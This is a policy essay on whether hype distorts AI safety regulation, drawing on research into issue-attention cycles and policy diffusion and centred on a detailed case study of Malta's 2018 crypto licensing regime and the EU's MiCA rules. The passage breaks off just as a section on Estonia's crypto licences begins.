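# Do hype cycles distort AI safety regulation? A comparison with crypto licensing booms

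## Hype cycles, policy diffusion and promotional regulation

AI safety regulation is the set of laws, standards and public testing programmes through which governments try to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Much of it dates from after November 2022, when the release of ChatGPT set off a rush of investment and publicity. Crypto-assets (digital tokens such as Bitcoin) had a comparable rush earlier. Between 2015 and 2022, several governments wrote rules for crypto firms partly to attract them. Many of these governments later cancelled licences in bulk, failed to police the firms they had admitted, or saw their country's reputation suffer. AI safety rules may be open to the same distortion, and judging this requires understanding how enthusiasm affects lawmakers and how rules spread between governments.

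Enthusiasm for AI, the expectation that it will bring growth, profit or national prestige, is distinct from attention to AI safety, which is concern about the harm it may do. The two can rise together, but an enthusiastic government may also come to see safety rules as an obstacle. In crypto, enthusiasm for the industry was a reason to write rules, because a licence made the industry look respectable.

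### Crypto firms and AI models

A crypto exchange is a company through which customers buy and sell crypto-assets. Most large exchanges also hold the assets for their customers, who then depend on the firm's honesty and solvency much as depositors depend on a bank, but usually without deposit insurance. Exchanges are one kind of crypto service provider, a firm that exchanges, holds or transfers crypto-assets for customers. A licence is a regulator's permission to run such a business. It normally comes with conditions, such as holding a minimum amount of capital or keeping customers' assets separate from the firm's own, and the regulator can withdraw it. Anti-money-laundering supervision is narrower. Officials check that the firm identifies its customers, monitors their transactions and reports suspicious ones, but not whether it could repay all its customers at once. Because an exchange can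 serve much of the world from one office, it can also choose the jurisdiction with the easiest rules or supervisor, a practice called regulatory arbitrage.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write text and software and carry out long tasks with little help, and the same abilities could help someone mount a cyberattack. Safety researchers also worry that a model may pursue goals its developers did not intend. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate. It often relies on developers for access to their models. A crypto firm may need a licence to trade, but in most places an AI developer can release a model without an institute's approval.

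### The hype cycle

Gartner, an American research and consulting firm, publishes charts called Hype Cycles, which place technologies on a curve of expectations over time. The curve starts with an "innovation trigger", a breakthrough or product launch that draws press interest, often before any usable product exists. Publicity then raises expectations to a peak, where a few success stories circulate alongside many failures. In the "trough of disillusionment", experiments fail to deliver, interest wanes and producers fold. According to Gartner, investment continues only if the surviving firms improve their products. Expectations recover in the last two phases, the "slope of enlightenment" and the "plateau of productivity", as users work out what the technology is good for and adoption spreads.

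Most technologies don't seem to follow the full hype cycle. The Economist collected Gartner's placements of dozens of technologies over the decades, extending work by the investor Michael Mullany, and estimated that perhaps a fifth go from excitement through despondency to wide adoption. Many others come into wide use without a slump. Of those that fall into the trough, about six in ten never recover. The sample comes from Gartner's own lists of fashionable technologies, so it probably misses many that spread without hype. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, examined the evidence for the model because companies use it to forecast and to plan their marketing. Later reviewers have complained of flawed methods and oversimplification.

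The term "hype cycle" is safer to use as a description than as a prediction. In a hype cycle, expectations about a technology rise beyond what it has delivered, then disappointment follows, and sometimes recovery. The uncertainty of recovery matters to regulators because promoters of a failing technology can cite the full cycle as a promise that the slump will pass.

The disappointment may also have little to do with danger. In its latest chart for AI, Gartner reports that concerns about generative AI have moved from what the models can do to whether applications work reliably and earn back their cost. A model that loses money for its owner can still help a criminal, so a government would be wrong to read this shift as a sign that the risks were exaggerated too.

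### Public attention and policy bubbles

*Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 article by Anthony Downs, describes a five-stage cycle of public concern through which American domestic problems tend to pass. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and alarms some experts, but the public pays little attention. Downs thought conditions were usually far worse at this point than by the time the public took an interest, and gave racism, poverty and malnutrition as examples. Dramatic events, such as the riots of 1965 to 1967, then bring on the second stage, alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. In the third, people realise what significant progress would cost, and in the fourth, their interest gradually declines. The last is the post-problem stage, which Downs, as quoted by the political scientist Matthew Cahn, called "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

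Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested Downs's issue-attention cycle on the organisations of the US federal government. They found that organisational activity peaked during or immediately after the height of public concern. If that holds generally, governments normally build agencies during surges of attention, so creating an AI safety institute during one is weak evidence of distortion. Critics of Downs object that he drew too many stages, overlooked how one issue can feed or crowd out another, and neglected the power of new institutions to keep attention alive. An AI safety institute might sustain attention by regularly publishing test results. The cycle is more worrying for AI safety than for Downs's examples because he wrote about conditions that people already suffered, while the gravest harms that safety researchers fear from AI lie in the future.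 Attention could therefore fade as the danger grows.

Government overreactions can also persist. Maor (2014), in *Policy bubbles*, defines a policy bubble as a policy overreaction that positive feedback reinforces over a relatively long time, imposing social costs without offsetting benefits. Spending that rises with public demand while the problem shrinks would be an example. Jones and colleagues (2014) define a policy bubble more simply as long-term overinvestment in a policy.

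According to Maor, a policy bubble begins when some people see a chance to gain from a policy, rally support for it and find others doing the same. It matures as optimism draws in followers and the press reports mostly good news. By then the policy's reputation can sustain itself, even if it rests on rumour or old results. Returns eventually diminish and the bubble deflates or bursts. Bubbles can be disastrous, as when China's Great Leap Forward led to a famine that killed tens of millions, but some do good. The British railway mania of the 1840s left behind a much larger rail network.

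Maor identifies a bubble by comparing government spending with the measured extent of the problem and with concern about it in parliament, the press and the public, preferably over fifty years or more. Nobody can yet do this for AI safety, because governments have had dedicated budgets for it for only a few years and experts disagree about the size of the problem. Anyone who calls today's safety spending a bubble is therefore assuming how large the problem is. The concept fits promotion better, because a government that spends heavily to attract an industry can eventually compare its spending with the jobs and tax revenue that followed.

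### How policies spread between governments

Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in their *Introduction* to a set of studies on the spread of free markets and democracy, say that policy diffusion occurs when earlier choices in other countries systematically affect a government's decisions. They distinguish four mechanisms. In learning, a government copies policies that worked elsewhere. In competition, it tries to keep up with rivals for firms, residents or money. In imitation, which some scholars call emulation, it copies a prominent government to resemble it. In coercion, it yields to outside pressure, for example from a powerful country or an international lender.

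The best-known attempt to separate the four mechanisms is a study of antismoking laws, *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008). It covers all 675 American cities that had at least 50,000 inhabitants in 2000, from 1975 to 2000. Shipan and Volden looked at limits on smoking in government buildings, limits on smoking in restaurants, and restrictions on young people's access to tobacco. For each kind of law, a city stayed in the data until it passed one, so they could estimate the odds that a city without the law would pass it in a given year. They controlled for population, income, education, the state's smoking rate and the strength of tobacco lobbying, among other things. They used a measurable stand-in for each mechanism, and the table gives the effects they estimated when they tested the mechanisms separately.

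| Mechanism | How Shipan and Volden measured it | Effect on a city's adoption of a law |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population already living under such a local law | Odds 49% higher for a ten-point rise in the share |
| Competition | Population of cities within ten miles that lack the law, divided by the city's own population | Odds 33% lower for a rise of one standard deviation |
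| Imitation | Whether the nearest larger city in the state has the law | Three times as likely if it has |
| Coercion | Whether the state has its own law, and whether state law bars local ones | Odds 26% lower with a state law, 94% lower with a bar |

The competition measure reflects restaurant owners' fear of losing customers to neighboring towns. If neither place has a law, a town next to a city five times its size scores 5 and the city scores 0.2, because the town could lose far more customers across the boundary by acting alone. In this study, coercion discouraged local laws. Cities had less reason to pass a law once their state had one, and the tobacco industry lobbied for state laws that would prevent cities from passing their own.

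With all four mechanisms in one model, each kept an effect, but the estimate for imitation fell to less than half its earlier size. Much of what had looked like copying the big neighbour was learning from cities across the state. When the effects of other cities' choices were measured after a two-year delay, the estimates for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter, while the one for imitation fell by nearly half and passed only a lenient test of statistical significance. This matched the paper's prediction, which was based on the reasoning that a government that wants to look like a leader copies it promptly or loses interest, whereas evidence that a policy works stays relevant and a rival's advantage lasts as long as its policy. The result concerns how long an example keeps prompting new adoptions, and does not establish that laws copied from a leader are shorter-lived.

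City size also mattered. A city of 50,000 had 59% greater odds of adopting a law if its nearest larger neighbour had done so. The figure was 34% for a city of 500,000, and the effect disappeared at about 1.2 million people. Larger cities learned more from others' experience and worried less about losing business, though they were no better than small ones at resisting their state. For small countries that courted crypto firms, the study offers more a hypothesis than a finding, because cities under one national constitution are only a loose model for sovereign states.

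The learning measure also has a weakness that matters more for crypto and AI than for tobacco. Shipan and Volden measured cities' opportunity to learn rather than learning itself, and defended this by arguing that antismoking laws worked and that cities seldom repealed them. They conceded that when evidence of success is limited, it is harder to tell what governments learn from one another's experiments. A count of countries with a crypto licence or an AI safety institute would therefore provide little evidence of whether governments had learned from one another.

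Competition does not always push standards down. Gilardi (2016), in *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research*, observes that the evidence weighs heavily against a uniform race to the bottom. A large market can raise standards, as California did with its environmental rules, and scholars call the European Union's version of this the Brussels effect.

### Bad policies and abandoned ones

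Shipan and Volden (2021), in *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)*, argued that good policies win out only when governments learn from one another. Learning requires experiments that others can observe, enough time to observe them, and policymakers with expertise and the right incentives. When a policy is complex or political bias interferes, states may fall back on competition, imitation and coercion, and bad policies can then spread as easily as good ones. Shipan and Volden define a good policy as one whose benefits exceed its costs or which achieves its stated goals, and they accept that states may weigh the costs differently.

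Shipan and Volden's leading example is the pandemic. In March 2020 California ordered its residents to stay at home, and by 2 April thirty-eight states had followed the first adopters, before anyone could measure what the orders did. Mask mandates spread much more slowly. Few states had one in April, but evidence accumulated through the spring, and by August most states had acted, including some whose leaders had earlier refused. Shipan and Volden treat the mask mandates as a case of learning. Most experts found the reasoning behind the stay-at-home orders plausible, so adopting them quickly was not necessarily bad policy, but it meant that governors were acting on a theory. In the Batten School interview *Why Do Bad Policies So Often Spread But Good Ones Don’t?*, Volden, who teaches at the school, added that critics also often fight over policies without waiting to see how they work.

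Governments can also learn when to abandon a policy. Volden (2016), in *Failures*, studied welfare-to-work programmes in the fifty American states between 1997 and 2002, the early years of a federal reform that left states free to experiment. He compared pairs of states and found that when both had the same policy and it failed in one, the other became much more likely to abandon it. Failure meant poor results in moving recipients into work, shrinking the welfare rolls or reducing poverty.

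States learned mainly from states with similar politics. For example, the Batten School's *New Research Confirms States’ Likelihood to Learn From One Another’s Failures* reports that conservative states did not abandon, at any significant rate, policies that had failed in liberal states. States with highly professional legislatures, where members earned almost $100,000 a year, learned more readily than those with part-time "citizen" legislatures, where members earned under $10,000.

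This worked because welfare offices count jobs and caseloads. The failures of a bad crypto regime also become visible eventually, through missing deposits or cancelled licences. But a useless AI safety rule may look successful for years because no disaster has happened, so foreign governments would have no failure to learn from.

### Similar laws without diffusion

Countries can pass similar laws within a few years of one another without copying. Simmons and colleagues start by assuming that each government decided independently, and ask researchers to show that domestic causes cannot explain the timing before attributing the laws to copying. A shared shock can prompt many governments to act at once. The rise in crypto prices in 2017 and the release of ChatGPT in 2022 were both such shocks, and legislators in many countries could have responded to either without influencing one another.

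Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008), in *A formal model of learning and policy diffusion*, argued that existing studies, including some of their own, could not distinguish states that learned from each other from states that experimented in isolation. Studies also measure the mechanisms of diffusion inconsistently. Gilardi reports that he and Martino Maggetti reviewed more than a hundred diffusion studies and found that researchers had used geographic proximity as an indicator of learning ten times, of imitation eleven times and of competition three times. If proximity can indicate any of three mechanisms, a finding that neighbours act alike does not explain why they do.

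*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares the lists that governments publish of the AI systems they use, with 8,368 records covering 72 countries. The registers shared a core of descriptive fields, but the study found no significant sign that their designs were converging over time or clustering by region. The shared fields might come from diffusion, or equally from officials using the same small vocabulary for the same task. Das and Guha write that to identify a mechanism, researchers need evidence of contact between adopters, such as a borrowed template or technical assistance from one government to another. To identify imitation, Gilardi suggests studying the policy debate, because once a policy is accepted, its opponents have to justify themselves and its supporters no longer do.

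### Promotional rules, durable rules and distortion

Promotional regulation consists of rules whose main purpose or effect is to advertise a jurisdiction or a government to firms, investors or voters. A durable rule is one still in force, staffed and enforced after the attention that produced it has gone. A promotional rule can become durable if the government later builds a competent supervisor to run it, and a law passed for more serious reasons may lapse because nobody funds it. Durable rules are not necessarily good, since officials can enforce a pointless rule for decades. A durable rule differs from one that merely exists in its enforcement gap, the difference between what the rule requires and what the regulator checks and punishes.

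Hype distorted a rule if the same government, with the same evidence, would have written a different one in a calmer year. Nobody can observe that other rule, so the case has to rest on indirect evidence, such as the reasons ministers gave at the time. If they spoke of investment, jobs and being first in the world, and the drafting papers hardly discuss the harm the rule is supposed to prevent, promoting the industry was probably the main purpose. Such talk proves little on its own, because politicians also advertise good laws.

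A rule also looks like a response to excitement when it follows a jump in prices or a rival's announcement, with no new accident or research to prompt it. So does a regulator's decision to admit firms faster than its staff can examine them. The strongest sign that a rule depended on publicity may be that the government stops enforcing it when the publicity fades, even though the risk has not changed.

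Enthusiasm for AI might also lead a government to weaken a safety rule or never write one, which seldom happened with crypto licensing. Researchers who look only at laws on the books would miss this distortion. Alarm might instead produce a rule aimed at whichever danger was in the news. Researchers could look for either effect by tracing changes to a proposal that officials had drafted and justified before the excitement began.

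Each of these signs can have a cause other than hype. Regulators also fall behind because they lack money or trained staff, and governments drop rules because better ones replace them. Hype is the more likely cause when officials knew they could not supervise the firms they were admitting but kept admitting them while the publicity lasted.

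## Malta's crypto licence, 2018 to 2026

Malta promoted its crypto rules more heavily than almost any other government and then admitted very few firms under them. An EU member state of about half a million people, it already had large online gambling and financial services industries when its government decided to attract crypto firms. In April 2017 Prime Minister Joseph Muscat's cabinet approved a national strategy for blockchain, the type of shared digital ledger that Bitcoin uses. Ministers began calling Malta the "Blockchain Island". In March 2018 Binance, one of the world's largest exchanges, announced plans for a Maltese office, and Muscat welcomed the company on Twitter. That September he told the United Nations General Assembly that cryptocurrencies were the inevitable future of money.

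Parliament passed three laws in July 2018. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority Act created a technology certification body, which later offered a certificate for AI. The Innovative Technology Arrangements and Services Act set out which blockchain systems that body could certify. The Virtual Financial Assets Act required crypto firms to hold a licence from the existing financial regulator, the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA).

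Malta's Virtual Financial Assets Act, prepared at the height of the boom, took effect on 1 November 2018, during a slump. Bitcoin had by then lost about two-thirds of its value since peaking at nearly $20,000 in December 2017.

Judging by the slogans, the government almost certainly wanted to attract firms, but the Act itself has mixed aims. The *Virtual Financial Assets Act* (2018, Legislation Malta) required the MFSA to consider investor protection, Malta's reputation, the applicant's suitability, and "the promotion of innovation, competition and choice" when deciding on a licence. The MFSA had to refuse any applicant who might endanger investors or Malta's reputation. In *The Nature and Art of Financial Supervision Volume II* (2020), it explained the purpose by describing the risks of leaving the sector unregulated and its wish for a market of "serious operators". It added that Malta's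 money-laundering rules for crypto went further than EU law at the time because they covered trades of one crypto-asset for another.

### How the Act worked

A firm first had to classify the asset it dealt in, using a test that the Act required the MFSA to devise. Electronic money and financial instruments, such as shares in digital form, stayed under older financial laws. "Virtual tokens", which holders could spend only on goods or services within a platform or a small network of platforms, needed no licence. Anything else that served as a means of exchange, a unit of account or a store of value was a virtual financial asset (VFA).

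Firms that ran an exchange for VFAs, held them for customers, or offered services such as brokerage and portfolio management then needed a licence. They could apply only through a VFA agent, which was a lawyer, accountant, auditor or corporate services firm registered with the MFSA. The agent screened the applicant before the MFSA did, and the MFSA called agents the first line of defence. The agent also advised the applicant on its duties, gathered evidence that its owners and managers were "fit and proper" (honest, competent and solvent), submitted the papers and answered the MFSA's questions.

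The arrangement spared a small regulator some work, but the applicant was the agent's client. The Act barred agents from ties that would compromise their judgement, though it specified that an agent's colleagues could sell the same applicant legal, accounting or consultancy services without this alone counting as such a tie. An agent who turned a firm away could therefore lose several kinds of work for their office.

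Firms already in business first sent the MFSA a letter of intent. They then had to attend a preliminary meeting, after which they had 60 days to apply. The application had to include a programme of operations describing the firm's systems and security, an address in Malta and a non-refundable fee. The MFSA checked the directors, the main shareholders and the source of their money. The Financial Intelligence Analysis Unit, Malta's anti-money-laundering agency, interviewed the person the firm had nominated to report suspicious transactions. Some candidates did so badly that the officials called them back for a second interview, and the MFSA told other applicants to nominate somebody else.

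Firms that relied on blockchain systems also had to hire a registered auditor to examine the technology, and every licensed firm had to keep a running log of its activity in Malta for inspectors. Applicants bore the burden of proof throughout. An applicant who satisfied the MFSA on the main points received an in-principle approval, which became a licence once the firm met the remaining conditions. The Act described the licence as a revocable privilege, so holders had no right to keep it.

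The rulebook divided licences into four classes according to how much harm a firm could do. Class 1 firms could give advice and pass on orders but could not hold customers' money or assets. Class 2 firms could hold them but could not trade on their own account or run an exchange. Class 3 firms could also trade on their own account, and Class 4 firms could provide every service, including an exchange. Minimum capital rose from €50,000 in Class 1 to €730,000 in Classes 3 and 4. The MFSA could fine a firm up to €150,000 for each breach without going to court. A court could impose a fine of up to €10 million, or three times the profit if that was more, and up to six years in prison.

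The regime's weak point was its transition period. Firms already providing services on 1 November 2018 could notify the MFSA and carry on. They had twelve months to apply for a licence and could then keep operating until the MFSA decided. In the meantime, they had to follow the rulebook on a "best efforts" basis. Decisions took so long that some firms served customers from Malta for more than two years before the MFSA had approved them.

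### From 180 firms to 15 licences

The following sequence combines figures from the MFSA's 2020 report with its updates in *The Nature and Art of Financial Supervision Volume VIII* (2023).

| Date | Stage | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Notified the MFSA that they would operate under the transition | 180 |
| By October 2019 | Declared that they had ceased business | 89 |
| By October 2019 | Sent a letter of intent | 34 |
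| Afterwards | Did neither, received a public warning and lost their company registration | 57 |
| By December 2020 | Submitted an application | 27 (23 of the 34, and 4 newcomers) |
| December 2020 | Held a licence / an in-principle approval | 1 / 12 |
| August 2021 | Held a licence / an in-principle approval | 11 / 4 |
| June 2023 | Had ever applied / had ever received a licence | 32 / 15 |

Press reports put the share of firms that gave up at roughly 70%, but the MFSA's figures imply a larger loss. Of the original 180 firms, 146 (81%) never sent a letter of intent, and another 11 sent one but did not apply, for a total of 157 (87%). Neither report shows a 70% drop at any stage. Counts also differ because a letter of intent is easy to mistake for an application, which would give 34 applicants from the original group instead of 23.

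The two reports also differ in places. In 2023 the MFSA dated the first licences to 2021, although it had already counted one on 23 December 2020. The later report gives 11 as the number of licences issued by August 2021, of authorised firms at the end of 2022 (including two that had not yet started and one that had suspended its business), and of active firms in June 2023. By June 2023, three of the fifteen firms that had ever held a licence had given it up and one had not begun to operate.

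Malta's crypto industry was smaller than the slogan suggested. The MFSA calculated that Malta had less than 0.5% of the world's licensed or registered crypto service providers, out of a reported total of 2,374. Malta's share did not include Binance, the firm that had brought it the most publicity. In February 2020, after a newspaper described the company as based in Malta, the MFSA announced that it had never authorised Binance and did not supervise it.

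### Why so many firms left

The MFSA said firms had told it that they did not go on to apply mainly because they found the framework "very stringent and too onerous". The rest of the record partly supports this, as most of the applications that did arrive lacked important documents even after the MFSA issued guidance. The MFSA had only four complete applications by the beginning of May 2020, six by June and thirteen by August. It then set a final deadline of 15 September and gave applicants three weeks to answer its questions, and they submitted the remaining documents on time.

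In 2020 the MFSA inspected all nine firms it rated as high risk. Some monitored transactions largely by hand with too few people. Some boards had directors who did not take part, and some compliance officers lacked independence. A few firms withdrew their applications after the inspections, and the MFSA oversaw the closure of their Maltese business. In 2023 it disclosed that some of the withdrawals made by August 2021 had been forced because of weaknesses in governance or anti-money-laundering controls.

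This is the best evidence for Malta's defence that a strict law drove weak applicants away. That would also explain why Malta never had to cancel hundreds of licences, since it had not granted that many. The government had promised to welcome the industry, but the officials who ran the licence did not lower the standard to admit more firms. Malta under the 2018 Act is close to the opposite of hype-driven admission as defined earlier, because the regulator admitted firms more slowly than they wanted and than ministers' speeches had suggested.

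But strictness cannot be the whole explanation. Notifying the MFSA was much easier than applying, so some of the 180 may have done it only to keep the option of applying. Many crypto businesses failed worldwide in 2018 and 2019 as prices fell, and some of the 89 that declared a closure would have closed under any law. A Maltese licence also had limited value abroad. To operate in another EU country, a holder had to notify the MFSA and then obey that country's own laws, whereas a bank or broker could already use one licence across the EU. A firm could reasonably decide that the costs were too high for the small market the licence gave it access to.

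The MFSA visited agents responsible for half of the applications under assessment and found that their checks were sometimes weak, especially on the competence of the people they vetted and the source of their wealth. Some agents were so small that the same employees did several jobs, which raised the risk of conflicts of interest. The MFSA had relied on these agents to screen firms that were already serving customers. Malta had registered 20 agents by the end of 2020, but only 10 were left by September 2023.

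The MFSA also eased some of its rules. In December 2019 it revised the rulebook section for service providers "to support innovation", since some requirements had proved too prescriptive to apply in every case. Based on the published reasons, the change could reflect either a concession to the industry or a sensible correction after a year of experience. But the MFSA kept the technology audits and interviews, and in August 2020 it added reporting duties for agents.

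After issuing the licences, the MFSA supervised firms fairly closely. It carried out nine broad inspections of newly licensed firms in 2021 and visited every active firm at least once in 2022. It recorded one administrative measure or penalty in 2020, four in 2021, one in 2022 and none in 2023 up to October. With about a dozen firms under supervision, the low number might reflect good behaviour or lenient officials. But the staff and the inspections outlasted the boom, so the licensing regime meets much of the definition of a durable rule.

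### Banks and the grey list

A crypto firm needs an ordinary bank account to pay its staff and take in customers' euros, but a licence did not oblige any bank to provide one. Malta's main banks had their own reasons for caution and mostly refused to serve crypto firms. In March 2018 American authorities arrested the chairman of Pilatus Bank, a small Maltese bank, on sanctions charges that prosecutors later dropped, and in November the European Central Bank withdrew the bank's licence. Maltese banks also depended on larger foreign banks to process payments in dollars, and those banks could cut off a partner whose customers looked risky. The banks were therefore more cautious than the government, and firms that had come for the Blockchain Island had to bank elsewhere.

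In early 2019 the International Monetary Fund listed crypto, online gambling and the sale of citizenship to investors among Malta's significant money-laundering risks. In June 2021 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the global anti-money-laundering body, put Malta on its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. Listed countries agree to fix specific failings by a deadline, and foreign banks often examine customers from those countries more closely until the failings are fixed.

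The FATF denied that crypto was a reason for grey-listing Malta, though commentators have often blamed the crypto campaign. The action plan the FATF agreed with Malta supports the denial, since none of its items concerned crypto licences. The plan required Malta to keep accurate records of who really owned companies, to punish companies and professionals who gave false or outdated information, and to use financial intelligence more effectively against tax crime and the laundering of its proceeds. The timing also makes the link doubtful. Moneyval, the Council of Europe body whose evaluation led to the listing, visited Malta in November 2018, the month the crypto Act took effect, so its evaluators could hardly have judged how well the regime worked.

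Malta left the FATF's grey list in June 2022. The failings that the FATF identified involved the company registry, the professionals who formed companies and the Financial Intelligence Analysis Unit. Crypto supervision relied on the same unit and on agents from the same professions. A government that invites a high-risk industry while these institutions are weak is taking a gamble, even if the industry is not what gets the country listed.

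### A licence for the whole EU

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) began to apply to crypto service providers on 30 December 2024 and replaced Malta's regime. Under MiCA, a firm licensed in one member state can serve customers in all of them. Firms already operating legally under national rules could continue while they applied for a MiCA licence, until mid-2026 at the latest. Hogan Lovells' *MiCA CASP authorisations ESMA recommendations in peer review report* notes that each country could choose a shorter period.

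Malta's own licence had been demanding and had opened few foreign markets, whereas a MiCA licence from Malta gave access to some 450 million people. Malta also had a head start, because it had supervised crypto firms under broadly similar rules for years and knew the companies that wanted to convert their licences. The large exchanges OKX and Crypto.com both received Maltese licences in January 2025, within a month of the new rules taking effect. In June, Reuters reported a senior regulatory official's doubts about the approvals. CoinGeek's *EU regulatory review criticizes Malta MiCA licensing process* cites the official as asking how such a small country could fully check and approve so many firms so quickly.

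The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national financial market regulators, had by then begun to investigate. In April 2025 its board decided on a fast-track peer review, in which officials from other countries examine a regulator's work. The reviewers studied how the MFSA had authorised one crypto firm, which ESMA did not name, and how it had supervised the firm in its first months. ESMA published the results on 10 July 2025. It gave the MFSA three separate ratings, BusinessNow.mt reported.

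| What ESMA assessed | Rating |
|---|---|
| Staff, resources and the set-up of supervision | Fully met expectations |
| Supervision of the firm after it had its licence | Largely met expectations |
| Authorisation of the firm | Only partially met expectations |

The reviewers criticised the MFSA for approving the firm while several "material issues" were still unresolved. They wrote that "the overall authorisation process should have been more thorough" and should have taken enough time for a proper assessment. According to Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation*, they could not see why the MFSA had not made the firm fix its main deficiencies during the application. A regulator has the most leverage before it grants a licence, because the firm needs the licence to do business across the EU.

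The MFSA welcomed the review and emphasised the overall finding that it was "largely meeting expectations". It presented the findings as support for Malta's position as a leading jurisdiction for digital assets. Mamo TCV's *ESMA supports MFSA's MiCA approach*, a commentary by a Maltese law firm, was similarly favourable and stressed the regulator's technical expertise and Malta's early start with its 2018 regime. Expertise does not answer the reviewers' main objection, because a regulator that understands the business well is better able to find a firm's weaknesses and insist that the firm fix them.

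ESMA's praise for the staff makes the authorisation harder to excuse. Regulators usually blame a hasty approval on a lack of people or skills, but the reviewers found enough of both. Competition for firms is another plausible explanation, as other countries were also racing to issue the first MiCA licences. But the review covered a single application, and no published evidence shows that anyone told the MFSA to hurry. ESMA treated the problem as wider than Malta and addressed broader recommendations to every national regulator, according to A&O Shearman's *ESMA peer review report issuing CASP oversight recommendations under MiCAR* (2025).

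Later figures suggest that the MFSA was an active supervisor, but they are inconclusive because they cover banks, insurers, funds and everyone else it supervises, as well as crypto firms. The Malta Independent's *MFSA imposed €570,673 in penalties in 2025* (2026) reported 1,849 supervisory contacts and 1,023 authorisations for that year.

### The dispute over who should supervise

In September 2025 the French, Austrian and Italian market regulators jointly called for changes to MiCA. They complained that national authorities were applying the same rules very differently in the first months, and asked for ESMA to supervise the largest crypto firms directly. They also wanted stricter conditions for firms that route European customers' orders to platforms outside the EU, and independent cyber-security checks before firms receive a licence. The head of the French regulator told Reuters that France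 might refuse to recognise a licence from another member state, and compared this step to an atomic weapon because of the damage it would do to the single market.

The three regulators' case did not depend on Malta having done anything wrong. Under MiCA, a French customer can lose money through a firm that French officials never examined, so a careless decision in another country can harm people in France. The country that grants the licence, meanwhile, gets the fees, jobs and tax revenue. Malta opposed the transfer of supervision, arguing that a central supervisor would add bureaucracy while the EU was trying to become more competitive. Its officials also had more experience of crypto firms than most of their critics. National supervisors are closer to the companies and can be quicker to reach, but this closeness also worries people who fear that small countries will grow dependent on the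 firms they attract.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the supervision of all crypto service providers to ESMA, as part of a larger package on financial markets. According to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026), finance ministers narrowed the proposal in October 2026, agreeing that only the most significant cross-border crypto firms should move immediately. They also kept a role for national authorities in a board that would decide on ESMA's regulation, strategy and budget. A separate executive board, with a chair and five independent members, would make decisions about firms under ESMA's direct control.

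Support for a transfer has grown since then. CryptoDesk's *La BCE veut placer les grandes plateformes crypto sous la supervision* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank, in its financial stability review of 18 November, endorsed giving ESMA the power to authorise, inspect and punish crypto firms. Cyprus Mail's *EU regulator plans wider supervisory role over crypto, clearing and tech providers* (2026) reports that ESMA's plans for 2027 include preparing for a wider role. In early December the European Parliament's economic committee voted 38 to 8 for a text that covers "significant" crypto firms, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back tighter EU-wide market rules, eyeing securities supervision changes* (2026). National authorities would keep checking some obligations while ESMA builds up its staff.

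None of this is law yet. Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate a common text, and the MFSA keeps its powers until that text takes effect. Both sides now favour moving the largest firms to EU supervision and disagree mostly about detail, so some transfer is likely. The effect on Malta depends largely on how the text defines "significant". MiCA currently applies the term to firms that average at least 15 million active users in the EU over a year. That threshold would leave most licence holders with their national supervisor, while a lower one would remove much of Malta's reason to compete.

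### What Malta copied, and from whom

Competition is the diffusion mechanism that best fits Malta's decision to legislate. Gibraltar had introduced its own rules for blockchain firms in January 2018, the Swiss canton of Zug was advertising itself as "Crypto Valley", and Maltese ministers talked openly of getting ahead. Malta tried to sell a demanding licence as a mark of quality rather than offer the lightest rules, which fits Gilardi's observation that competition does not always lower standards. The strategy failed commercially because few firms in 2018 wanted such a mark enough to pay for it.

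The MFSA acknowledged that its requirements reflected existing EU legislation on investment services and that the rules for new crypto-assets mirrored the EU's rules on prospectuses, the documents that companies must publish when they offer shares to the public. Das and Guha ask for this kind of evidence of a borrowed template. The borrowing looks like imitation, but a regulator that had applied these laws to brokers for years could also claim to have learned that they worked.

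Malta had much less to learn from other countries' crypto regimes, because none had run long enough to show results. It learned most clearly from its own experience, as it revised the rulebook and tightened its control of agents. Outside pressure played a part in enforcement, where the MFSA explicitly referred to the expectations of the International Monetary Fund and Moneyval. MiCA fits the idea of coercion less well, because Maltese officials helped to negotiate it, although it binds Malta whether or not Malta likes the result.

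MiCA resembles Malta's crypto law, and Malta's defenders often cite this as proof that the country was ahead of its time. When the MFSA compared the Commission's 2020 proposal with Malta's law, it found the two generally aligned, with similar lists of services and similar duties for firms. It attributed this to both drawing largely on MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, so the similarity does not show that Malta influenced MiCA. Some influence is possible, since Malta passed on its experience during the negotiations, but the EU did not adopt the most distinctively Maltese features. MiCA has no agents and no compulsory certification of a firm's technology. It requires firms to notify the authorities of a new crypto-asset's prospectus-like document instead of waiting for approval, and its rules on internal organisation are less prescriptive. In 2023 the MFSA made plans to abolish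 the role of the agent to match MiCA.

MiCA is better evidence that Malta was right to choose a conventional financial licence than that it invented something. It also changed how governments compete for crypto firms. In 2018 they could compete through the text of their laws. Since December 2024 the text has been the same in every member state, so a firm choosing where to apply can compare only the supervisors, including how quickly they decide and how much they require first.

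## Estonia's crypto licences, from over 2,000 to about 50

Estonia, an EU member state of about 1.3 million people, issued roughly 25 crypto licences a week in 2019. Malta had issued 15 in total by June 2023, more than four years after its law took effect. Estonia had put the licence into its anti-money-laundering law. The agency in charge had few legal grounds for refusing applicants and only a handful of officials to check licence holders.

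### A cheap and quick licence

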